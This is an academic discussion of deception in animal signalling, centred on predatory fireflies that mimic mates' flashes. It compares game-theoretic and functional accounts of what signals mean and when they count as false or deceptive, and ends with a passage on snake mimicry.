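A man who says that his 2015 boat dates from 2015 or 2016 is telling the truth, however his statement affects the buyer's guess. The tests so far can't take its truth into account, because they depend only on what the receiver expects and what he gets. Another reply to the objection starts from what the signal means. If a flash means "there is a mate here", then a predator's flash is false no matter how well the males discount it.

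This reply needs an account of what a flash means. Unlike the word "watch", which has a dictionary definition, a flash can only get its meaning from how fireflies use it, and predators use it too.

### Why "mate or predator" is never false

In his 2010 book, Skyrms proposed that a signal rules out some states, and that its *propositional content* is that one of the remaining states holds. When only mates flashed, the flash meant "mate". Once predators flash too, it means "mate or predator", which is true whichever of them sends it. Davis asks in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* whether we should then rename the mating signal a "mating or prey-luring signal".

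Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that no signal can be false on this account. A signal's content excludes a state only if senders never use the signal in that state, but the content is false only if a sender uses the signal in an excluded state. Both conditions can't hold at once, so misusing a signal only adds to the states its content allows and never makes it false.

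Philosophers knew this as the *problem of error* long before anyone applied it to signalling games. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for leopards, and occasionally one gives it for a cheetah. We would like to call this a mistake, but if the call means whatever it is correlated with, it means "leopard or cheetah" and the monkey is right. Skyrms and Barrett point out that treating human conversation the same way would make falsehood impossible there too.

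Birch, following the philosopher Fred Dretske, rejects repairing the account by letting a signal's content leave out any state that has become improbable enough. One reason is that a signal could then mean two things separately without meaning both together. Suppose we ignore chances below 1%, and a call leaves a 0.8% chance that the animal is not a leopard and, independently, a 0.8% chance that it is not close. The call would mean "leopard" and it would mean "close", but it would not mean "a leopard, and close", because the chance that at least one is wrong is about 1.6%. To apply this repair to the fireflies, we would also have to ignore a chance of one in three.

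Another traditional solution treats false signals as malfunctions. Birch thinks this suits errors of perception better than lies, since an animal that sends a false signal to its own advantage may be functioning perfectly. A hunting *Photuris* female, for example, is certainly functioning perfectly when she sends a false signal.

### What the signal would show if senders were honest

Birch proposes instead that a signal means what it would show at the nearest separating equilibrium, where senders use a different signal in each state. If the population is already at such an equilibrium, the signal means what it actually shows. If the game has separating equilibria but the population isn't at one, the nearest is roughly the one that requires the smallest change in behaviour. If the game has none, we look for the smallest change to the game itself that would create one, such as changing what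 a signal costs.

Birch's example is the Philip Sidney game, in which an animal that is either needy or healthy can signal to a relative, who then decides whether to give it water. Suppose the two are siblings, so each counts half of the other's gains and losses as its own. Water is worth 10 to a needy animal and 6 to a healthy one, and the donor loses 4 by giving it away. Overall, the donor gains by giving water to a needy sibling, because half of 10 is more than 4, and loses by giving it to a healthy one, because half of 6 is less than 4. But a healthy animal still wants the water, which is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to it after subtracting half of the donor's loss.

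Suppose also that a quarter of the animals are needy, and that signalling costs 3. At one equilibrium, all the needy animals and a third of the healthy ones signal, and donors respond to three signals in four. Half of the signals then come from healthy animals. No separating equilibrium exists, but a small change, raising the cost to 5, would create one. Healthy animals would stop signalling, and the signal would show that the sender was needy. Birch concludes that the signal already means that the sender is needy, and that it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

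The same reasoning applies to the fireflies. Predators gain by flashing, so no equilibrium separates them from mates. But if one lured male in ten gets eaten and predators lost more by flashing than a tenth of a meal, they would stay dark. Mates would still flash as long as they gained more from a mating than they lost by flashing. A flash would then mean that a mate was present. (Predators and empty patches would both be dark, so we have to merge them into a single state, "no mate", to get one signal per state.) If only predators flashed, the arrangement would not last, because males would stop coming and predators would gain nothing by flashing.

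The nearest separating equilibrium may still be far from how the signals are actually used. Skyrms and Barrett describe a game in which sender and receiver have the same interests. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, she sends signal 2 one time in a hundred and signal 3 otherwise. In the separating equilibrium that requires the smallest change, she sends signal 2 in state 2. So on Birch's account, signal 2 means state 2, and every use of it is false because she sends it only in state 3. Yet the receiver who gets it knows the state for certain and responds in the best possible way.

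### Where interests coincide

Skyrms and Barrett instead propose dividing a game into contexts and defining a signal's content by the equilibrium that players would reach in the contexts where sender and receiver have the same interests. On their account, "wolf" means wolf because villagers shout it to warn each other. It would still mean wolf if crying wolf for fun became more common than it is in the story.

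A male firefly and a receptive female of his own species both gain if he approaches her, but he loses if he approaches a predator. So we remove the ten patches with a predator from the forest of sixty. Of the fifty that remain, only the twenty with a mate produce flashes, so a flash means "mate". The result would be the same if we removed two hundred predator patches instead of ten. Skyrms and Barrett add that in some species most alarm calls are false, and that fake Louis Vuitton handbags may account for most uses of the name.

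Skyrms and Barrett's account doesn't apply where there is no context of common interest. It also needs an addition when receivers have become wary of everyone. Villagers who respond slowly to every shout are no longer responding in the best way to honest ones, so their behaviour isn't an equilibrium even in the contexts of common interest. In that case, Skyrms and Barrett borrow Birch's idea and look for the equilibrium that this behaviour is close to.

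Once we restrict the contexts in Skyrms and Barrett's version of the game, the only senders left are *Photinus* females, ready to mate or not. Darkness would then mean "a *Photinus* female who isn't interested", so a *Photuris* female resting in the dark would, oddly, be sending a false signal. We can avoid this problem by denying that darkness is a signal, but the problem shows that our choice of contexts adds the species to the meaning. Within those contexts, the flash distinguishes only receptive females from unreceptive ones.

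### What keeps the signal in use

Shea and colleagues define a *functional content* that depends on who benefits from the receiver's response. They first work out what each player would get, on average, if the receiver chose the best single act and ignored all signals. This is the player's baseline. A state enters the content of a signal only if, when senders use the signal in that state, both players do better than their baselines. Its weight is proportional to

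P(state given signal) × the smaller of the two players' gains over their baselines

and the weights add up to one. The idea is that these are the states that explain why senders go on sending the signal and receivers go on responding to it.

The male gains 10 from a mate and loses 5 on average by approaching a predator and 6 by flying to an empty patch. Without signals, he would stay away and get 0. When he answers a mate's flash, both of them do better than they would without signals, but when he answers a predator's, only the predator does. The content of the flash is therefore "mate", with a weight of 1, although a third of all flashes come from predators. Skyrms and Barrett do a similar calculation and get the same result.

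Unlike probabilities, functional content distinguishes the firefly case from System 1.1, the mating game in which terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal. In that game, the male takes both kinds to the beach and gets a payoff of 8, more than his baseline of 6.7, and the females get 10 instead of 4. Both states therefore have equal weight in the signal's content, so the signal means "terrestrial or amphibious" and is true.

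The accounts agree about the firefly but not about the other examples:

| Signal and sender | Birch | Skyrms and Barrett | Shea and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash from a predator | "Mate": false | "Mate": false | "Mate": false |
| Signal 1 from an amphibious female, System 1.1 | No definite content | No definite content | "Terrestrial or amphibious": true |
| The same, System 1.2 | "Terrestrial": false | No definite content | "Terrestrial or amphibious": true |
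| Bet with a weak hand | "Strong": false | No definite content | No definite content |

The mating game already has a separating equilibrium, so Birch's account requires only a change in behaviour. If each kind of female has her own signal, the male takes terrestrial females to dry land and the others to the water. No female then gains by borrowing another kind's signal, because no signal would make the male choose the beach. In System 1.2, terrestrial females send most of the signal 1s, so signal 1 would come to mark them. In System 1.1, it could come to mark either kind. Poker has no separating equilibrium, because a sender whose bets always showed a strong hand would gain by starting to bluff. A large enough fine could deter bluffing, but it isn't obvious that an equilibrium that requires such a large change still counts as "near".

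On Shea and colleagues' account, the amphibious female in System 1.2 is not a deceiver, although Fallis and Lewis called her one in 2019. Shea and colleagues' conclusion seems reasonable, since she gains nothing by misleading the male.

Poker is a harder case. Whatever the players do, their winnings add up to the pot, and so do their baselines. A bet can't leave both players above their baselines in any state, so it has no functional content. Shea and colleagues suggest that each player could have a separate content when interests diverge, but then a bet would mean "strong" for the sender, who gains when the hand is strong, and "weak" for the receiver, who gains when it is weak. So a bluff can't be classed as false on two of the three accounts, although it is the clearest case of deception by the test of accuracy. A definition that covers both fireflies and poker will probably need both kinds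 of test.

### Fallis and Lewis change their minds

In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis still say that the victim of a mimic learns something true: that he is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic. But they now hold that he is misled and deceived anyway, and they offer a new account of propositional content to explain how. They also argue that earlier accounts of content and of deception give the wrong results for certain signals.

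The connection between misleading and accuracy has changed since 2019. A signal can now mislead a receiver because of its content, even though he has learned something true. This need not make the empty cup misleading, because nobody uses it as a signal, so it has no content that could be false.

According to *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023), Fallis and Lewis apply game theory to stick insects that imitate twigs, as well as to animals that flash or call. They do this by treating the twigs as "degenerate senders", whose interests are constant.

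### Uses that would undermine the signal

Godfrey-Smith, one of Shea's co-authors, had earlier proposed a way to identify deceptive signals without first saying what they mean. According to Fallis and Lewis, he distinguishes uses of a signal that help to maintain the arrangement between senders and receivers from uses that, "if more common, would undermine it", and counts only the second kind as deceptive. With the payoffs above, a male does well to approach a flash as long as there are no more than two predators for every mate. More mates would give him more reason to approach, and enough additional predators would make him stop.

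Fallis and Lewis turn this into a test. A signal's use in a given state is undermining if, were senders to use it more and more often in that state, the receiver would at some point do better to respond differently. They then argue that a use can be deceptive or undermining without being both. In System 1.2, an amphibious female who sends signal 1 makes the male less accurate, but he would still take amphibious females to the beach even if they all always sent it. When she sends signal 2, the honest signal, she makes him more accurate, but if amphibious females sent it more than eight times in nine, he would respond by taking them to the water.

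The second example is more convincing because it depends only on the claim that an honest signal isn't deceptive. The first depends on counting the swapped signal as deception, and the accounts in the table differ on whether it is.

The test also fails to count the predatory firefly's flash as deceptive. If every predator already flashes, predators can't flash any more often. Even if only a quarter of them flashed and the rest then joined in, males would still do best to approach. The flash becomes an undermining use only if we imagine more predators, not just more flashing by the existing ones. But if we allow changes in the number of senders, both uses of the shared signal in System 1.1 are undermining too. The male chooses the beach only as long as each kind of female sends at least a fifth of the signals, so a large enough increase in either kind would change his response. The revised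 test would therefore count withholding as deception.

*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez 2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be as frequent as one likes without undermining the transfer of information. Fallis and Lewis reply that Martínez defines undermining too narrowly, because he counts deception as undermining only if it makes the receiver stop distinguishing between signals altogether. In one of his games, if the sender always used signal 3 in state 1, the receiver would give up his usual response to signal 3 and always choose act 2. Fallis and Lewis count this as undermining, even though the receiver would still attend to the other signals. Much of this disagreement is about what "undermine" should mean, but Martínez's result still counts against the idea that deception must stay rare to avoid undermining the signalling that the deceiver relies on.

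McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception relative to the population that uses the signal. In Fallis and Lewis's summary, a sender *misuses* a signal if the true state is more likely, and some false state less likely, when she sends it than when an average sender does. If the population includes mates, the predator misuses the flash, because a flash from her always means a predator and an average flash does so one time in three. If the population consists only of predators, who all flash alike, she doesn't misuse it. If we count the mates, an amphibious female in System 1.1 also misuses her signal, although she only withholds information.

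### When mimics outnumber mates

Most of the flashes that answer a *Photinus* male may come from predators, although calling "mate" the usual meaning of a flash suggests that most come from mates. *Dicent Symbols in Mimicry* estimates from Lloyd's observations that a male may be more than five times as likely to get an answer from a predator as from a mate. At five to one, only one answer in six comes from a mate.

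None of the three accounts requires most senders to be honest, but functional content does require that males still gain by responding. If a mating is worth 10, males gain at these odds only if they lose less than 2 on average when they approach a predator. If they lose more, they will stop coming, and the flash will have no functional content because it no longer affects what anyone does. The same flash could therefore be a lie in one forest and meaningless in another where predators catch a few more of the males they lure. This makes some sense, since males who ignore a flash aren't deceived by it either. Mimics whose model has died out are a harder case, because no honest users remain and only the signal's history could give it a meaning.

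Birch acknowledges a different problem, which arises when no single separating equilibrium is nearest. Suppose there are 100 states and 99 signals. Each of 98 signals identifies one state, and the last covers the remaining two. Adding another signal would create several separating equilibria, and nothing determines which of the two states the shared signal would then stand for. It seems excessive to conclude that signals in such an orderly system have no content.

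Shea and colleagues' account of functional content has trouble with costly signals. In the Philip Sidney game with a signalling cost of 5, the signal reveals perfectly who is needy. The donor gains 1 by giving water to a needy sibling but loses 2.5, half the signal's cost to that sibling. Without signalling, he would have kept the water and got 0. Because he does worse than this baseline, the signal has no functional content, although it plainly seems to mean "needy". Shea and colleagues discuss cases where both animals are worse off with signals than without, and suggest using a baseline closer to the equilibrium, but leave the details open.

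In *Models, Information and Meaning*, Artiga doubts that such models can explain what meaning is. Every model starts from a list of states, and what a signal means depends on that list. If the only states are "firefly" and "no firefly", a flash means "firefly", and a predator's flash is true because the predator is also a firefly. If modellers are free to choose the list, meaning depends on their interests, and it is hard to see how meaning could then explain why males approach. If instead a principle determines the list (say, that states differ when they affect the receiver's fitness differently), Artiga thinks that principle will be a theory of meaning, so the model would presuppose the theory it was supposed to provide.

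Artiga also asks why common interest should rule out error. If vervets who want to help each other regularly give the leopard call for cheetahs, Skyrms and Barrett's account makes the call true of both, and the problem of error returns. Artiga grants that common interest is more likely to rule out lying than mistakes. Artiga thinks functional content may share some of these difficulties, though it is not the main target of the criticisms.

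These arguments weaken a general theory of meaning more than they weaken the conclusion about the firefly. The male's interests give a reason to distinguish mates from predators that doesn't depend on what a flash means, and a biologist can use that reason without reducing meaning to anything simpler. Artiga allows for this too, comparing signalling games to a machine that modelled the British economy with water running through pipes and was useful even though money isn't water. But if Artiga is right, we can't defend the claim that the flash means "mate" by saying that the meaning is already there in the pattern of signals and acts.

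### A falsehood without a victim

A defender of the objection can accept that the predator's flash is false and still deny that it deceives an adjusted male. Stein's managers report inflated earnings, but investors correct for the inflation and arrive at the right figure. In Skyrms and Barrett's game, signal 2 is always false on Birch's account, but the receiver always knows the truth. Sobel would say that such a statement can be a lie without deceiving anyone. So the content accounts may have shown only that the predator lies, not that it deceives the male.

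For Shea and colleagues, deception requires more than false content. The receiver must also respond in a way that harms him and benefits the sender. Otherwise, the sender has only attempted to deceive. By this standard, the investors and the receiver of signal 2 are not deceived, but a male who flies to a predator is. Although he expects some flashes to come from predators, he does exactly what he would have done if every flash came from a mate.

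Giving him another option shows how much depends on this. Suppose he can stop at a distance and inspect the sender, which brings him 8 if she is a mate and 0 if she is a predator. His choices after a flash are then worth

approaching: 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 5 = 5

inspecting: 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 0 ≈ 5.3

so he inspects. The flash still means "mate" by Shea and colleagues' definition, and a predator's flash is still false, but she gets no meal and he loses nothing compared with staying away. This is a falsehood without a victim. In the original case, he has the same probabilities, but no such option, and she eats some of the males who come.

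The defender can reply that harm isn't deception. The male judged the odds correctly and was unlucky, just as someone who eats wild mushrooms knowing the risk may be poisoned without being deceived. But a poisonous mushroom usually gains nothing by looking like an edible one, whereas the predator flashes because males respond to mates' flashes. Under Searcy and Nowicki's definition, this is deception, because the definition depends on how the male responds, not on what he expects. That gives biologists a good reason to call the flash deceptive, but it doesn't show that the male made an error.

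Other accounts try to find the error in the male. Fallis and Lewis now say that he is in error, not just the flash. Artiga and Paternotte hold that a deceptive trait has the function of putting the receiver in the same representational state that the thing it imitates would produce, but with false content. They deny that this content is "sexual partner or predator". If a predator's flash puts the male in a state that means "mate", he is in error however often such errors occur.

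Artiga and Paternotte's account works less well for a receiver who keeps track of the odds. An experienced buyer in the bazaar may think only that the watch has a two-in-three chance of being real. Genuine sellers and frauds both leave him with that belief, and it isn't false in either case. Artiga and Paternotte suggest in a footnote that raising the probability of a false representation might be enough for deception. But System 1.1 meets that condition whenever an amphibious female sends the shared signal, since the signal makes the male think she is more likely to be terrestrial. This change would therefore make it difficult to keep hiding the truth separate from deception, as they want to do. So on their account, the male firefly is clearly in error only if the flash puts him in a state that is simply true or false, rather than one that represents a mate as twice as likely as a predator.

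## Judging receivers that have no beliefs

A male firefly may not represent a mate as twice as likely as a predator, or represent anything at all. The same doubt applies to bees that try to mate with orchids, and even more to bacteria. According to the objection, an adjusted receiver has correct expectations, but a receiver without beliefs may have no expectations.

If a signal can mislead a male only by moving his probabilities away from the truth, and he has no probabilities, then no signal can mislead him, and even the first mimic would have deceived nobody. The objection would then succeed too easily. Both sides agree that the first mimic did deceive, so both need something other than belief to represent what the male "expects".

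### Frequencies in the forest

Skyrms's definition does not require beliefs. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, explains that the probabilities in it are objective probabilities from the receiver's standpoint. They take account of the signals that have reached the receiver, regardless of how he interprets them. After a flash, the probability of a predator is 1/3 because predators send ten of the forest's thirty flashes. A biologist could work this out by counting flashes, without examining any males.

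Other writers describe the probabilities as if they belonged to the receiver. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* equates a signal's meaning with "how it makes a receiver update its probabilities", which seems to require a receiver that updates. Stegmann (2018), in *The Content of Animal Signals*, finds a similar problem in research on animal behaviour. Biologists often use Bayes' rule to describe how a signal reduces an animal's uncertainty while staying neutral about what happens inside the animal. Stegmann argues that if the rule is only a tool for predicting behaviour, it only justifies treating signals as if they had content.

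Counting flashes avoids this problem, but it makes the males' adjustment irrelevant. Under the logarithmic rule, a predator's flash stops misleading males once four of the ten predators flash, even if no male has adjusted.

The probability that a flash comes from a predator doesn't depend on whether approaching is still sensible. Suppose a mating is worth 10, all ten predators flash, and a male loses 25 on average by approaching one. Answering all thirty flashes would then bring males 20 × 10 − 10 × 25 = −50. Males that kept approaching because their ancestors did would be badly adjusted, but the probability of a predator after a flash would still be 1/3.

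Adjustment matters again if we count flashes over the whole period in which selection shaped the males' response. If all of that period came before the mimicry, the probability of a mate after a flash is 100%. Suppose instead that half of it did, and that there were twenty flashes a night before the mimicry, all from mates, and thirty a night after it, twenty of them from mates. Then mates sent forty of every fifty flashes, and the probability is 80%. But Skyrms's definition doesn't specify how far back to count, and males without beliefs have no estimate of the probability that could settle the question.

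### What the male's behaviour can show

We can infer very little about the probabilities from what the male does, because many different expectations would lead him to approach a flash. We could ask a buyer in the bazaar which figure he has in mind, but a firefly may not have one.

The same behaviour can fit different beliefs about a signal, which is a problem for both sides of the debate. Suppose a male stays away from a patch until he sees a flash, and then approaches. He behaves as if the flash had raised the probability of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3, but also as if it had lowered that probability from 1/2 to 1/10. So his behaviour shows neither that he is calibrated nor that the flash has misled him.

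The probabilities can still describe what a best response would track, which helps biologists work out whether males could do better. But saying that the male "expects" one flash in three to come from a predator then describes the forest, not what the male believes. Birch also doubts that biologists could apply measures of accuracy in the field, especially when epistemologists don't agree on which measure is correct.

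### Judging what the receiver does

Another approach is to consider only how the receiver acts, not what he expects. Birch quotes a definition of this kind from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper. They consider a signal that senders use in more than one circumstance and that always gets the same response. Receivers usually benefit from responding, but deception can occur if, in another circumstance, the response benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

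The predatory firefly clearly fits this description. Males usually benefit from approaching a flash, but are harmed when a predator sent it. Approaching can be the best response overall and still harm a male in a particular case, so the description fits whether or not males have adjusted to the predators.

However, the definition also seems to cover the shared signal in System 1.1. When the male goes to the beach instead of the water, he benefits if the female is terrestrial. If she is amphibious, she benefits at his expense, although she only withheld information.

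The definition also excludes deception that helps the receiver. Birch's example is the southern pied babbler, a bird of the Kalahari. Adults give a "purr call" when they bring food, and nestlings learn to associate the call with food by the age of 14 days. Just after the young leave the nest, adults also purr in the minutes after an alarm call, when they have no food. The young birds come towards them, away from where the predator was seen. Birch thinks this is probably deception, even though it may save a young bird's life.

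Birch's own definition depends on why the receiver responds. A signal sent in one state deceives if it meets two conditions. First, it produces a behaviour there only because that behaviour benefits receivers in some other state, which the signal makes more probable. Second, sending it is part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because this behaviour benefits someone. The behaviour need not benefit the sender or harm the receiver.

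By this definition, the predator deceives an adjusted male. He approaches because approaching mates has been beneficial, and her flash raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3. The amphibious female in System 1.1 does not deceive, because taking her to the beach is a good compromise for both kinds of female that send the signal. A poker bluff also counts as deception, although two of the three accounts of content could not class it as false. The receiver folds because folding saves him money against strong hands, and the bet makes a strong hand more probable. But if four hands in five are strong and the sender bets on every hand, a bet does not change the probability of a strong hand, so her bluffs no longer deceive him.

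The definition therefore handles the standard cases well, and it could apply to a bacterium as well as a person. But as with Searcy and Nowicki's definition, meeting it doesn't show that the male is mistaken about anything. Birch treats "deception" as a technical term and judges definitions by how useful they are to biologists, not by how well they match ordinary usage. A defender of the objection could accept that the predator exploits the male but still say that most people wouldn't call this deception, because he has the odds right.

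*Problems for Predictive Information* (2020) compares theories that define communication by the information it carries with theories that define it by its influence on receivers. The two usually count the same acts as communication, but the paper argues that they describe deceptive signals differently in some natural systems that are not evolutionarily stable.

### Deception as a function

Some philosophers think the male must be in error if he is deceived, but that the error need not be a false belief. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use the idea of biological function. A trait's function is the effect that explains why selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Artiga and Paternotte's definition has two conditions. A state is deceptive if and only if

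- it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of preventing the receiver from acquiring a particular piece of information; and
- it does lead to a misinformative state.

The first condition excludes honest mistakes such as mistaken alarm calls, because the function of alarm calls is not to misinform others. Human intentions can also give something a function, so the definition covers lies as well as mimicry. It doesn't mention benefit or harm, because some lies help the listener and others hurt the liar.

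Artiga and Paternotte also find a version of the objection in McWhirter. McWhirter says that if every sender uses a signal in the same ambiguous way, nobody is using it misleadingly, because receivers have learned to respond to that use. Artiga and Paternotte reply that McWhirter considers the population only at a single moment. They imagine a mutation that suddenly makes many senders misuse a signal. McWhirter's definition could count that as deception, but they call it a collective error, since the misuse spread for reasons other than its effect on receivers.

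This reply shows that how senders use a signal now may not be enough to make it deceptive, but not that receivers who have adjusted are still deceived. To show that, the definition would need to say what a misinformative state is, which Artiga and Paternotte deliberately left open in 2017. They allowed for Skyrms's definition of misinformation and for a functional one, in which a state is misinformative if its function is to occur under a certain condition and it occurs without that condition.

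Birch objects to the first of these readings. An honest sender with fewer signals than states has to use one signal for two states, and that signal is misinformation by Skyrms's test. If selection favoured the signal because of its effect on the receiver, the signal would also count as deception, even though the sender has been as helpful as possible. Reading "misinformative state" as a false belief would avoid this result, but would leave out animals that have no beliefs.

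### A false state in the receiver

In *Deception as Mimicry*, Artiga and Paternotte accept this criticism and replace the "misinformative state" with a representational state whose content is false. The trait must have the function of causing this state by partly copying something else. For example, a stick insect's shape has the function of putting a bird in the state that a twig would put it in. Since the insect isn't a twig, the state's content is false.

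They use "representational state" very broadly. The receiver needs no concepts and doesn't have to notice a resemblance. On one simple theory they mention, an internal state represents a mate if the mechanism that produces it has the function of producing it when a mate is present. Deception then requires that receivers first evolve states that represent things, and that other organisms later evolve ways to trigger those states falsely.

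The new definition no longer counts hiding the truth as deception. Artiga and Paternotte's example is the monarch and the viceroy, two butterflies that look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees one can't tell which it is, but the shared pattern is not there to make the bird represent anything falsely. If keeping the bird ignorant were enough for deception, almost all mimicry would count as deceptive, and we would lose the useful distinction between mimicry that deceives and mimicry that doesn't.

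Camouflage may or may not be deception, depending on the predator's state. If the predator is in a state that means roughly "there is no prey here", an animal that blends into the background maintains that false state, which is deception. If the predator has no state about prey at all, the animal only prevents it from acquiring a true one. Finding out which is the case in a real predator could be very hard, but Artiga and Paternotte don't think much depends on it.

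Whether the flash has the function of misrepresenting depends on why selection favoured it, and the content of the male's state can depend on what selection favoured in males. Neither requires an equilibrium, so the male's response need not be the best now available, and the trait need not be stable. For example, some male scorpion flies imitate females to get the insects that other males bring as courtship gifts. Artiga and Paternotte count this as an adaptation although it has never spread to all males.

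They think signalling games lead people to the wrong kind of definition. A game specifies payoffs and strategies, and its players can be as simple as you like. A definition that uses only these elements has to leave out whether a receiver misrepresents the world. They point out that even a true statement can deceive. If I know that you distrust me, I can truthfully tell you that a road is dangerous so that you will falsely believe it is safe.

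If this is right, the objection is wrong to assume that a deceived male must be responding badly. He can respond optimally to the flashes in his forest and still be in a false state when a predator answers him. But this argument requires him to have states that can be true or false, and for some organisms that is doubtful.

Bacteria communicate with chemicals, and one strain might exploit another's response. Artiga and Paternotte consider two ways to treat such cases. If bacteria have some minimal form of cognition, as some writers believe, they can deceive and be deceived in the full sense. If they don't, such cases only look like deception, because they share features that usually go with it, such as a signal, a benefit to the sender and harm to the receiver. On the second view, a bacterium and a firefly could have the same strategies and payoffs, yet only the firefly would be deceived,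 whereas Birch's definition would treat them alike.

### Deceivers that send no signal

Krstić (2023), in *We Should Move on from Signalling-Based Analyses of Biological Deception*, takes the argument against signalling models further. Krstić argues that some deceivers don't send a signal, so an analysis of signals can't be a general theory of deception. Artiga and Paternotte put stick insects in this group, since a stick insect, like a twig, doesn't send a signal. Krstić concludes that the functional account is the best theory available.

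Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, extends this account to people who deceive themselves. Krstić had planned to define deception as a kind of manipulation but dropped that plan, partly because of Artiga and Paternotte's arguments. Krstić now holds that something is deceptive when it misleads and its function is to mislead. Animals and plants can therefore deceive without intending to, but they can't deceive by accident.

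This formula explains what separates deception from accidents, but it doesn't define misleading, and the dispute about the adjusted male is over whether the flash misleads him at all. One of Krstić's examples has the same difficulty. Some crayfish have large claws with little muscle in them, and pick fights as though they didn't know how weak they were. Krstić says the function of such claws is to mislead, and that the crayfish may even be deceiving themselves. But Krstić also notes a possible reply, that they are only bluffing and have suffered no "epistemic harm". To settle that, we would need to know what counts as an error for a crayfish.

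The objection still applies when there is no signal. Suppose a bird meets a thousand twig-shaped objects and one of them is an insect. Checking them all would waste its time, so ignoring them is the best response. A defender could say that the insect doesn't mislead this bird, since the chance that a twig-shaped object is an insect really is one in a thousand. To disagree, we would have to say that the bird's state simply means "twig", which is the same kind of claim as saying the male firefly's state means "mate".

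### Can the male's state still mean "mate"?

Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* (accepted in 2026) gives that claim some support. Withrington argues that biologists treat animal signals as capable of being correct or incorrect, and that a theory of content should explain this practice. The theory Withrington proposes covers states inside an animal as well as signals. The content of either depends on the past occasions that explain why selection favoured the system. On those occasions, the content must have both made the response beneficial and helped to cause the state or signal. If several things qualify, the content is the one most important to the benefit.

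The second condition keeps the content from becoming too specific. The flash doesn't depend on fertility as such, so the content of the male's state is just "mate". A theory based on benefit alone might imply that the content is "fertile mate", because only matings with fertile females help to explain why males approach.

On Withrington's account, a firefly's flash doesn't mean "mate or predator", because approaching a predator has never benefited a male firefly. Withrington does allow some contents of this form. A vervet monkey's leopard call may mean "leopard or hyena or…", because responding to each of these animals helped to establish the call. Stegmann looks at what flashes coincided with when males acquired their response, and similarly concludes that a flash means "female of the same species" whoever sends it.

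A more serious rival is that the male represents only "a flash with the right delay". A predator's flash would fit that description too, so the male would not be in error. Some philosophers hold that toads represent small moving things, not prey, because such things trigger their snapping. Withrington replies that the researchers who studied toads described them as recognizing prey by its size and movement. If we shouldn't defer to biologists on this point, the functional account doesn't show that the male is mistaken.

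Even if the state originally meant "mate", selection has since acted on males in the presence of predators, and that might have changed the state's meaning, depending on what selection changed. In the simplest case it changed nothing, because approaching still benefits males overall. If a mating is again worth 10 and a male loses 5 on average by approaching a predator, males who answer all thirty flashes gain 200 from the mates and lose 50 to the predators. Males would still approach if there were no predators, but they would stop if there were no mates. The mates therefore explain the response, and the state can go on meaning "mate".

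Under Birch's definition, the two uses of a signal differ in the right way if responding in the deceptive case has had no feedback on selection or learning. Read literally, this would exclude every adjusted male, since deaths among males that approached predators certainly affected selection. But those deaths selected against approaching, so they can't be why males approach. The definition still covers adjusted males if we ask only what is responsible for the response.

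Selection might instead make males choosier about which flashes they answer. Suppose a male ignores half the predators' flashes, but also a tenth of the mates'. He then gets 180 − 25 = 155, slightly more than the 150 he would get by answering every flash. This is a real adjustment to predators, but it strengthens the case that his state means "mate", because selection has tuned the state to occur with mates and not with predators. The state is therefore in error when one of the five predators he still answers triggers it.

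The case for deception is weaker if selection has given males a new response. Suppose they inspect the sender from a distance. They again gain 8 from a mate, but now lose 0.5 on average with a predator because she still catches a few of them. Over thirty flashes, inspecting is worth 160 − 5 = 155, compared with 150 for flying straight in. Without predators, flying straight in would be better. So both kinds of sender explain why males inspect, and the state that makes a male stop may mean "mate or predator". If so, that state is true even when a predator goes on to catch him.

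But the state may still mean "mate", and selection may have changed only how cautiously males act on it. The two kinds of male would behave the same way, so telling them apart would require knowing how their nervous systems work. Birch's definition doesn't depend on which kind they are. Males come near because of mates, even though they stop short because of predators, and a predator that catches one has exploited his tendency to come near.

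## Checking whether real receivers have adjusted

The males in these examples have adjusted by assumption. The objection applies to real animals and people only if they respond in the best way to the mix of honest and dishonest signals they meet. Everyone agrees that the first mimics misled the first males, so if most receivers are still adjusting to their deceivers, the objection applies to few real cases.

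### What adjustment would look like

Suppose that responding to a false signal costs a receiver c, and ignoring a genuine one costs him L. He does best to respond as long as the share of genuine signals is above

c ÷ (c + L)

If a bird loses one minute of feeding by fleeing from a false alarm, and ignoring a real alarm is as bad for it as losing 99 minutes, this threshold is 1%. A bird that always flees is then fully adjusted whether 90% of alarms are genuine or only 5%. So if responses weaken as mimics become more common, receivers are probably keeping track of how often alarms are genuine, but they may also be doing so if responses stay the same. To find out whether a response is the best available, biologists would need to know how much harm each mistake does as well as how often alarms are genuine. None of the field studies described below measured both.

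How receivers adjust also matters. A monkey that runs from a false alarm survives and can learn from it, but a male firefly caught by a *Photuris* female is eaten, so unless males learn from narrow escapes, only selection can make them warier. The same applies to animals that attack coral snakes. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2009), in *High-model abundance may permit the gradual evolution of Batesian mimicry*, write that the venom kills most predators and that many potential predators avoid the snakes' colours innately.

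Selection can be much slower in one direction than in the other. Suppose some predators avoid brightly banded snakes, others attack them, and offspring inherit their parents' habit. If coral snakes are common and attackers leave 10% fewer offspring than avoiders, avoiders increase from 1% of the population to half in about 44 generations. If the coral snakes then disappear, avoiders only miss some meals. If they leave 1% fewer offspring than attackers as a result, attackers need about 460 generations to increase from 1% to half.

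### Predators where mimics are common

The scarlet kingsnake, a harmless snake of the southeastern United States, has red, yellow and black rings like those of the venomous eastern coral snake. This is *Batesian mimicry*, in which a harmless species gains protection by resembling a dangerous one, called its model. In museum and published records, counties average 2.6 coral snakes for every scarlet kingsnake in Florida, but only 0.4 in North Carolina, at the edge of the coral snake's range.

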